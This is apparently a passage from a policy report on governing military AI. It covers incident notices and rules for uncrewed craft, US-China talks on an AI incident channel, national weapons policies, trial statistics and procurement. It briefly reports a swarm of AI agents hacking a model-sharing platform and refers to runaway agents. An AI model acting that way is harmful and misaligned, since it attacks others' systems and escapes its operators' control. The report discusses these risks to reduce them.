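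States may be more willing to demonstrate a military AI system than to disclose how it works. The Vienna Document requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the other participating states. Miotto thinks states could do the same with AI, for example by showing how an armoured vehicle plans its route, without handing over the code or training data. Armies like to display new equipment, so even adversaries might agree to such demonstrations. Visitors would learn what the vehicle is for, but little about how often it fails.

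### Contact points and incident notices

A contact point for military AI incidents would cost a state almost nothing and require it to disclose only a telephone number. The UN's cyber directory lists diplomats and technical experts, but after a drone accident, states would need to reach a duty officer who can contact the unit operating the drone.

Notifying other states of incidents requires more commitment. Under the Vienna Document, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous incident should inform the other participating states, and any affected state may ask for an explanation. Miotto would apply this to AI. For instance, if a drone's navigation failed and it crossed a border, the operating state would quickly tell its neighbour that a malfunction had caused the crossing.

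He also wants states to build a shared record of incidents, listing the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong, such as an airspace violation or a mistaken target. Members of the treaty banning biological weapons already exchange information on disease outbreaks in a similar way. States might learn from such a record that several armies had the same navigation fault, but it would also give an enemy a list of weaknesses. Rivals will probably report only what the other side has already seen, so a fuller record is more realistic among allies. Romansky recommends an oversight body that gathers information, modelled on the EU's AI Act, and allies could have it keep the record.

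### Rules for uncrewed craft

Horowitz and Scharre's most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based on the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near another state's forces, particularly at sea and in the air, and let the two militaries consult about deployments and incidents. It need not be legally binding, but they think it should be in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

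The best rules would be ones that a state harms itself by breaking. For example, a driver who uses the wrong side of the road is likely to crash. By contrast, naval rules in the First World War required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which made the submarines easy to sink, and the rules collapsed. A rule that an uncrewed boat must always broadcast its position could fail for the same reason once a navy wanted to hide the boat. A rule that the boat must turn away from a crewed ship at 500 metres would be less demanding, and the ship's crew could check compliance on radar.

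Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a rule that autonomous craft fire only if someone fires on them first. If every state followed it and the software always recognised attacks correctly, no craft would start a fight. But if one craft mistakes a signal flare for a shot and fires, the other will fire back, as its own rules allow. A rule that uncrewed craft withdraw when attacked would be safer for peacetime patrols, though navies would lose more boats.

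Marking autonomous craft, as originally proposed, is a weaker measure. Paint, lights or a radio signal would show how much a craft does without an operator. Pilots send a similar signal when they tip a wing to show an opponent their missiles. The opponent can see the missiles, but would have to trust the owner that a light showing "autonomous" is accurate, and many craft can switch modes during a mission. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal which others trust but misunderstand may be worse than none. A simpler mark would show only that nobody is on board. A ship's crew can often verify that by looking, and it would help a captain judge whether shooting would kill anyone, but it could also encourage a rival to seize the boat.

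States could also keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that two states claim. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous craft alone, because a neighbour could see a boat in the zone but not whether software or a remote operator was steering it. Agreement is hardest in the places that most need a ban, because a government may fear that staying out will weaken its claim. Zones that both sides already treat as disputed are the best candidates. Simple limits can hold even in a fight, as when Indian and Chinese soldiers clashed on their border in 2020 and both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably kept the death toll down.

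A related proposal is to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers. As of 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed nuclear-armed craft of this kind, so a promise would have required little change. The promise would add to existing pledges on human control of launch decisions. A rule covering only craft that return to base would probably not apply to Russia's Status-6, which is a one-way drone.

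### Joint exercises, and the measures compared

Officials from rival states could hold tabletop exercises in which they respond to a scripted malfunction using real telephones. States already run such exercises with the UN's directory of cyber contacts. The exercises would show whether the number works, whether the person answering has authority to speak, and whether both sides understand the form the same way. A live exercise with uncrewed boats would test more, but it would also show a rival how the boats manoeuvre, so it suits allies better. Researchers can run games between the two sides without committing any government, though this also limits what the games can achieve.

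The ratings in the table are judgements. "Rivals" means states that might plausibly fight each other.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | What it reveals | Can others see compliance? | Who might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing policy and doctrine | Misjudged intentions (modest effect) | Little | They can see the text, and sometimes whether conduct fits it | Most states |
| Exchanging test methods | Rushed, unreliable systems (modest) | Some know-how, depending on the method | Hardly | Allies; rivals for safety tests only |
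| Contact points | Delay in a crisis (modest alone) | Almost nothing | Yes, by calling | Nearly all states |
| Incident notices | An accident taken for an attack (large) | That something went wrong | Yes, if the incident is visible | Rivals, for incidents both can see |
| Incidents agreement for uncrewed craft | Collisions and unplanned shooting (large) | Some patterns of movement | Yes, by radar and eye | Rivals with fleets of their own |
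| Marking craft as uncrewed | Misreading who is at risk (small to modest) | That nobody is aboard | Mostly | Some navies, in peacetime |
| Keeping uncrewed craft out of areas | Encounters in tense places (large, but local) | Little | Yes, if all uncrewed craft are banned | States that already accept a buffer zone |
| Joint exercises | Confusion in using the other measures (modest) | Little at a table, more at sea | Yes | Rivals at a table, allies at sea |

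Incident notices and an incidents agreement suit military AI best because they deal with events that both sides can observe. The agreement is meant to prevent collisions, and the notices limit the consequences of any that still happen.

China would probably have mixed views on an incidents agreement. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in its armed forces, cited the 1972 agreement when he proposed confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI. But the earlier objection to safer American patrols near China's coast would also apply to uncrewed patrols.

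### The American proposal to China

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". NDTV Profit's *US-China AI Deal To Open Communication 'Hotline'; Trump To Take Final Call* reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on advanced chips were not part of the proposal. China made no commitment in its first response, and Xinhua, the state news agency, said only that the two sides had discussed issues relating to AI.

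Events in civilian AI had made the subject urgent. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it was not deliberately attacking if such agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that the warnings could also cover autonomous systems whose actions might look like an attack. That is the reporter's interpretation, and neither government has published such a term.

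Within a week, China had agreed in principle. At their summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's nearly identical statement still used "AI".

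By November Bessent was describing a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report of his speech, adds that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

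The two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders had said about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent's wording could be read as a limit on armed forces, while Xi's could apply to any AI. Neither account defines a major action, and a single boat on patrol would probably not count as one.

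The planned channel still lacks much of what the space experts' test requires. The public accounts don't identify who would send or receive a warning, or what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The only deadline is "promptly", and no one has explained how either side would confirm that the other had complied. Companies have no stated role, although the developer of a runaway agent would often be the first to know about it. The two countries have so far promised only to build a channel, and the next chance to settle its terms is the leaders' meeting in Miami in mid-December.

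The Chinese and US armed forces are negotiating separately. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By mid-November it was still unsigned. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that China had proposed the memorandum and was keen on it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that officers from both sides discussed further channels in Washington on 2–3 November, but that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

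This leaves a gap for accidents with uncrewed craft. The AI talks run through the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier for the economy, who would not normally handle a collision at sea. According to the experts in Kommersant's summary, the existing naval arrangements suit accidental collisions but not a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea. An accidental collision could turn into such a crisis within hours.

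### A collision in a contested strait

Suppose states A and B both claim a strait. A patrols it with five uncrewed boats that follow a programmed route while operators ashore monitor them by radio. One night, the radio link to one boat fails, its software misjudges the wake of B's patrol ship, and the boat tears a hole in the ship's side. The collision injures four of B's sailors, and no one is aboard the boat to answer the radio.

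The two navies could have agreed in advance on a notice with these terms:

- **Trigger:** An uncrewed craft touches, fires on or damages the other side's ship or aircraft, or enters its airspace or territorial waters without orders. The navy must report the event whether or not AI caused it, because establishing the cause could take weeks.
- **Content:** The time and coordinates, whether anyone is aboard, whether the operators still control the craft, the orders they have given to other craft nearby, any craft they can't reach, and an offer of help. The sender need not explain the software.
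- **Channel:** Duty officers in the two naval headquarters, on a line staffed day and night, with copies to both foreign ministries. They send the first message without political approval, on a form that exists in both languages.
- **Deadline:** Thirty minutes after the operating navy learns of the event, an update within three hours and a report on the cause within 30 days. The other side may also ask first, and must get a reply within 30 minutes, even if it is only "we are checking".

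A's duty officer might send this:

> "At 02:10 our uncrewed boat 3 struck your patrol ship. We did not order this. No one is aboard, and we do not control the boat. We have ordered our other four boats to move ten miles south. Boat 5 has not acknowledged the order and may continue its patrol until 05:00. Our rescue vessel can assist. We will send our next message by 05:45. This notice does not affect either side's claims."

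The last sentence and the use of coordinates instead of place names let an officer in a contested strait send the form without conceding the other side's claim to the waters.

| Time | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The boat hits the ship and nobody answers the radio | The same |
| 02:20 | B's captain sees four more boats on radar and fears a coordinated attack | The same, and the captain may still fire in self-defence |
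| 02:45 | B's headquarters has only the captain's report | B's headquarters receives A's message and passes it to the captain |
| 03:00 | The boats continue on their route towards the damaged ship, and the captain sinks two | Three boats turn south as announced, and the crew watches boat 5 |
| 04:30 | A sends a frigate to protect the other boats, and B sends aircraft | A's rescue vessel waits outside the strait for B's answer |
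| 06:00 | Ministers meet with armed forces within range of each other and a video of the sinking online | Ministers meet to argue about blame and compensation |

The notice doesn't help during the first 35 minutes, so the navies would also want rules on distance and on what a boat does when it loses its link. The notice's most useful sentence may be the one about boat 5. Horowitz and Scharre warn that leaders who want to stop fighting may be unable to recall craft that are out of contact. If A had claimed to have withdrawn all its boats, that claim would have looked like a lie when boat 5 arrived.

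Most collisions at sea end without shots, so the notice would usually prevent only some anger and a few hours of alarm. It would matter most in the rare case where the captain is frightened, the two governments are already quarrelling, and other craft are still moving.

### Cheap talk, lies and legitimacy

A's withdrawal is harder to fake than its statement that it did not order the collision. A could easily make that statement even if it were false, so a sensible rival might ignore it. But B can watch the three boats turn south, and a state that wanted to press an attack would be giving up boats it needed.

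Suppose a severe crisis produces 100 collisions, half of them accidental and half deliberate. After an accident, the responsible navy sends a notice 90% of the time, which makes 45 honest notices. If attackers send a false notice half the time, there are 25 false ones, so the chance that a collision was an accident is 64% after a notice and only 17% without one. If attackers always send a notice, the chance after a notice falls to 47%, and the notice is worthless. But if a notice counts only when the other boats visibly withdraw, and attackers are willing to do that one time in five, the chance rises to 82%.

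This also partly answers the worry that states would send false notices. An aggressor could use a notice to blame its software for a deliberate attack. But A would remain responsible for its boat whatever the cause, and the agreement could require compensation in every case. B might also recover the wreck and compare its track with A's account. If B caught a navy lying, nobody would believe that navy's next honest notice. That penalty would do little to deter a government about to start a war, which could use a false notice to gain an hour of surprise. B should therefore keep its own ships ready while it checks the message.

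Restraint could also be one-sided. Horowitz and Scharre note that democracies often have internal procedures that hold them to their agreements, so a rival that cheats could gain from a code that limits weapons or research. Notices and distance rules carry much less risk, because a navy gives up little by following them and can stop as soon as the other side does.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons worry that rules for how autonomous craft should behave may suggest that such craft are acceptable, and that governments opposed to a treaty can offer notices and hotlines instead. Puscas records this division in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Non-aligned states, among others, insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace binding law, while Turkey wanted to prioritise them. Britain argued in 2023 that the measures do not rule out a later treaty and that states would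 still need them to implement one.

The concern is reasonable, since a government can use a hotline as an excuse to delay a treaty. But the boats are already at sea, and people near them face the risk now, whatever diplomats decide in 2028. Moscow and Washington agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, so a confidence-building measure need not prevent a treaty. States that want a ban could join an incidents agreement on condition that its text takes no position on whether any weapon is lawful.

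## What can a single state do at home?

A government can adopt most safeguards on military AI without an agreement with other states. A navy, for example, can program its uncrewed boats to keep clear of other ships. Yet few governments have written such safeguards down. According to UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), most national AI strategies leave out defence or barely mention it. UNIDIR published the final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), on 19 October 2026. It covers the technical, legal and political questions a government should settle.

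The draft covers a system's whole life, from purchase to disposal, and treats a strategy as a document that a government keeps revising. Armed forces can adapt procedures they already have, because they have long governed new weapons through a mix of binding rules and softer guidance (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025).

### A list, limits and a responsible officer

A ministry first needs a list of the AI systems it uses, which can be hard to compile. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute, that AI is usually a component of something else and that one weapon may contain several AI functions. Some functions arrive as upgrades, so a drone bought years ago could gain target recognition without a new purchase to review.

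Argüello (2026) recommends in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* that the list include software versions, suppliers, subcontractors and sensitive datasets. The datasets matter as much as the software, because a list of the data each system uses might have exposed the unlinked records behind the Minab school strike, though someone would still have had to connect them.

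The ministry can then set limits for each system. A useful limit names a task, a type of target and the conditions of use. Staff might have approval to use a program to find armoured vehicles in open country by day, but need separate approval to use it in towns or to look for people.

Someone also has to be accountable for each system. Britain has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer in every command and major defence organisation. Such an officer needs the power to suspend a system, because a commander in the middle of an operation has little reason to do so.

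### Three national policies

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the American policy on autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, but it requires developers to test them realistically. Senior officials must also approve each weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt, as are weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from incoming fire under an operator's supervision. The policy has never required a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains.

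The 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, the automation-bias researcher and then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, had called its basic approach sound. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

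The directive also excludes unarmed craft, cyber tools and munitions that an operator guides remotely, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. The directive does not cover decision support either, so a program such as Maven does not need this review.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the chain of software from sensor to strike as itself a weapon system, which might bring targeting programs under the policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*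 argues for the smaller step of tightening the existing definitions.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is buying faster. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command is still a plan, with a target date of October 2027. The office preparing it will also develop a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the Pentagon will fit a thorough legal and safety review into such short timetables.

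Britain's policy is broader. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers decision support. In November 2025 the defence ministry also began piloting the AI Model Arena, which compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Britain is also trying to speed up procurement, and has capped digital programmes at three years and equipment programmes at five. Its new purchasing rules don't cover how its commitments on responsible AI fit into that schedule.

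Ukraine has the strongest reason to put speed first. Its military units can buy directly from an online market, run by the state agency Brave1, that lists more than 1,000 products. Each product reportedly goes through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. The government has said it does not intend to regulate AI in the defence sector.

| | United States | Britain | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
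| What the policy covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Every defence project that includes AI | Products that Brave1 funds or sells |
| Main check | Senior approval before development and before fielding | A responsible officer in each command | Legal and ethical review before sale |
| Main weakness | Decision support and cyber tools fall outside | Purchasing rules don't mention responsible AI | Outsiders can't judge how strict the review is |

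A government starting now could combine the British scope with the American approvals, which give officials two set points to say no. Neither feature guarantees much, since Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how these states apply their principles in procurement.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Before approving a system, a ministry has to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose it is considering software that recognises armoured vehicles in drone video, and wants evidence that the software fails in fewer than 1% of uses. Testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures.

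If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. It is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean trials, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

A system with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20. A supplier that ran 20 such series and showed the ministry only the best one would therefore have almost a two-in-three chance of presenting a series with no failures. The ministry should fix the number of trials beforehand and run them itself, or at least watch them all.

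Software that meets the requirement can also often fail the test. A system that fails once in 200 uses, half the rate the ministry allows, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can plan a longer series that permits a failure or two, since one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, supports the same 1% bound. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 355 strikes a day, it would mean three or four failures a day if each strike relied on the software once.

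This holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose the software fails in 0.5% of uses in clear weather and 20% in fog. Testers who work only on clear days might well see no failures, but if a quarter of real missions take place in fog, the true failure rate is about 5.4%. Adding a few foggy days to the trials isn't enough. If six of the 300 trials are in fog and all six succeed, they show only that the failure rate in fog is below about 39%. A ministry that needs the 1% bound in each of four conditions needs about 1,200 trials.

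The trials must also be independent. Three hundred video frames from one flight over one valley share the same light and terrain, and often the same vehicles, so they may count as only a handful of trials. An enemy will also look for conditions in which the software fails, and trials cannot include camouflage that has not been invented yet.

The bound also applies only to the version the testers used. An update may improve most results and break a few that worked before, so strictly speaking the testers must start counting again from zero. Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts, which pushes armies to update often. A ministry that accepted monthly updates would need 300 new trials each month to keep making the same claim. It could automate many of them with recorded video, provided the supplier never sees the recordings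 and so cannot train the software on them.

Tests show only some of the ways a machine-learning system may fail, so even a careful defence ministry will have gaps in its evidence. The ministry can wait for better evidence or field the system under tighter limits. Tighter limits are often the better choice, since a system that has passed tests only in daylight can still be useful if it is used only during the day.

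### Legal review and training

Most states must review new weapons for legality, but the quality of a review depends on the information the lawyers receive. For the vehicle software, they would need the approved use, the trial results for each condition, and an account of what the operator sees and can stop. They could then approve the software for open country and refuse it for towns. They should review it again after any update that changes what it recognises.

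A ministry can also review decision-support software without first settling whether the law requires it. Its lawyers would ask whether an officer who relies on the software as planned could still verify targets and judge civilian harm. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that one state that took part in UN-backed regional consultations in 2025 has set up a unit within its armed forces to ensure that its military AI complies with humanitarian law.

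Training has to extend beyond operators, and the draft guidelines also list developers and the officials who write policy and regulation. Commanders need to know what a confidence score means before they set a daily target quota. Operators need practice in rejecting wrong results, reporting them and carrying on without the system.

Lack of money and poor organisation can limit what a state does at home. A study of the Kenya Defence Forces, among the conference posters published by UNIDIR (2026), concluded that AI had improved decision-making. It also found inadequate training, limited computer infrastructure in some areas, weak coordination between departments and slow policy updates.

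### Recording errors and retiring systems

For each recommendation an AI system makes, its log should record the software version, the input, the output, the reviewer's decision and how long that decision took. The Pentagon has adopted part of this for software development. Since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Staff must also treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any change that affects safety or security.

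A state should record near misses along with accidents, because they are more common and don't require anyone to explain a death. The false report about the Chinese ship would be a good first entry. Officers will report such cases more readily if the people who collect the reports don't also decide promotions. The records can also inform testing, since they show how the software performs under conditions that no trial included.

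The ministry should decide in advance what would make it suspend a system, such as a certain number of wrong flags in a week. Otherwise the decision falls to people who have come to depend on the system. Argüello lists the steps for retiring a system permanently: deleting data, revoking passwords and other credentials, disabling access, retiring hardware and documenting the process, so that nobody can reuse a model or its data without permission. The unit using the system also needs another way to do the work, so some analysts may have to keep practising without software.

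### Buying from a foreign supplier

Most states will buy or rent military AI. Under "AI as a service", the supplier runs and updates the software, usually through the cloud. The state gets current software without hiring many engineers, but the version it tested may not be the one it uses a month later.

Argüello proposes five questions to settle before signing. The right-hand column of the table suggests terms that would answer them.

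| Question | Terms to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | The supplier installs nothing until the buyer has repeated its tests; urgent security fixes come separately |
| Which foreign laws and orders bind the supplier? | A copy that runs on the buyer's own computers, and notice of any order that could affect service |
| Can the buyer test, audit and explain the system? | Logs stored in the buyer's country, in a format its staff can read, with the right to show them to investigators |
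| What happens after an incident? | A deadline for reporting faults, including those other customers find, and the buyer's right to suspend use |
| Can the buyer leave? | Return of its data, usable documentation, and support while it moves to another system |

Contract terms can't settle the second question, because if the supplier's home government bans exports or orders the company to cut off service, the company will probably obey, whatever it promised. Even the United States began the Iran campaign with a model from a supplier it had just fallen out with. A smaller buyer would have less influence over the company and fewer alternatives.

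A state can run a model with publicly available weights on its defence ministry's own computers, so that no foreign supplier can switch it off or read the queries. But the ministry then has to secure and test the model itself, and an enemy can download the same model and practise fooling it.

Small states also have little bargaining power, and a large supplier may refuse such terms or charge heavily for them. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods, so that companies can design to meet these expectations from the start. This would work better if several buyers published the same list. Argüello suggests sharing model contract clauses and checklists, which would also save each ministry the cost of drafting its own.

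### What smaller states asked for

Many of these concerns came up at the five consultations held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York during 2025. Afina, who attended all of them for UNIDIR, reports that most participating states expected to buy military AI from abroad. They asked for training designed for buyers, and they wanted suppliers to pass on knowledge during and after a sale. They also wanted systems trained on data that reflect local conditions, and help with computing capacity and data storage. Some delegations wanted to learn how other states conduct legal reviews.

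Priorities differed by region. African states worried most about armed groups getting hold of the technology. Many Latin American armed forces mainly do non-combat work such as disaster relief and building infrastructure, and several states from the region objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" in talks about responsible use. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East wanted a network of research centres. Many states also regretted that poor coordination between their ministries made it harder for them to take part in international talks. A national strategy could help with that at little cost. Participants mentioned strategies from Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam, among others, though some are general AI strategies that may also apply to the armed forces.

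These requests are hard to reconcile with Argüello's advice that help with evaluating and supervising systems should come before access to sensitive capabilities. That order makes sense for safety, since a ministry that can't test a targeting program shouldn't rely on it. But a government whose soldiers already face an armed group's drones may see the advice as a reason for richer countries to withhold equipment. Donors could avoid some resentment by offering equipment together with help testing it, starting with defensive systems.

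Nobody has settled who would pay. Participants pointed to cuts in international aid and asked which institution could run the training. UNIDIR says it already offers an online collection of national AI policies and a fellowship for women diplomats, but neither provides a test range for ministries. Neighbours with similar terrain could share one. Four states that bought the same vehicle software for the same conditions could each run 75 of the 300 trials and pool the results, as long as they all used the same version.
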